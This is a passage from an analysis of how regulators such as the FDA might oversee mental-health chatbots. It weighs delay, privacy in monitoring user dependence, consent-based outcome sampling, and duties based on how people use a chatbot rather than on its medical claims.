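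Delay is a more serious objection, since some people have no other care. Philip Rutherford of the National Council for Mental Wellbeing told the committee that "something is better than nothing with appropriate controls". Liran agreed only if the benefits outweigh the risks, which would take a trial to determine. A supervised pilot can give some people access in the meantime. Clarkson warned that settling for "better than nothing" could mean wealthy people see a human while everyone else gets a bot.

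Strict rules for therapy products could also send people to general chatbots with less evidence behind them. Jacobson warned the committee against allowing therapy products only by prescription or for one diagnosis at a time, and asked it to consider the widespread use of unregulated models. That risk is a good reason to keep the rules proportionate, but it doesn't show that a therapy product is safer than ChatGPT.

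Monitoring raises a privacy problem because the data that reveal dependence, such as how someone feels without the chatbot, are among the most sensitive. Jackson asked who would own such records, and Dorsey feared that somebody could use them against a patient's family for generations. Spichak cites a 2026 preprint that found 17 of 20 language models share raw conversation data with third parties.

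Companies can monitor outcomes without reading everyone's conversations. They could ask a random sample of users for consent, send them short questionnaires and pass only the scores, hours of use and model version to an independent research group. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, which would make the results less certain. Maddox wanted health care providers to control the data from such products because technology companies have different incentives. For a general chatbot with no provider involved, an independent group would have to control the data.

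The hardest objection is that the scheme may miss the chatbots that matter most. If duties depend on medical claims, a company that makes no such claims avoids the FDA's full requirements, however many of its users are depressed, while a company that tests its chatbot as a treatment and advertises the result must meet them. Sneha Dave, who directs the patient group Generation Patient, urged the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. That would cover more users, but it could require a treatment trial for a product that nobody sells as a treatment.

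A better solution is to base some duties on how people use a chatbot. A company that knows many people bring psychological problems to its chatbot could be required to test the replies before every major update and monitor a sample of users afterwards, however it markets the product. It would need a randomised trial only if it wanted to claim that the chatbot treats depression. The FDA may lack the power to impose these duties on products that are not medical devices, so legislators would probably have to, as New York and California have begun to do with crisis protocols.
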